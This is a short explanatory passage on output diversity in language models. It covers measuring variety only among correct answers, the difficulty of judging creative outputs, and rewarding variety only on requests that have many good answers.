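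Developers can separate useful variety from error by measuring variety only among correct answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Two versions of OLMo each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct solutions. Poems and metaphors have no answer key, so people have to judge whether an unusual answer is also a good one. The metaphor experiment did not check this, and Verbalized Sampling relies on a language model to judge it.

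Developers can aim for different levels of variety on different requests. A model could refuse a dangerous request in the same way every time and still offer a different metaphor to each person who asks for one. Developers could try to achieve this by rewarding variety only on requests with many good answers, provided they can recognise those requests. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort tens of thousands of real requests in much this way, so rough sorting is already possible.
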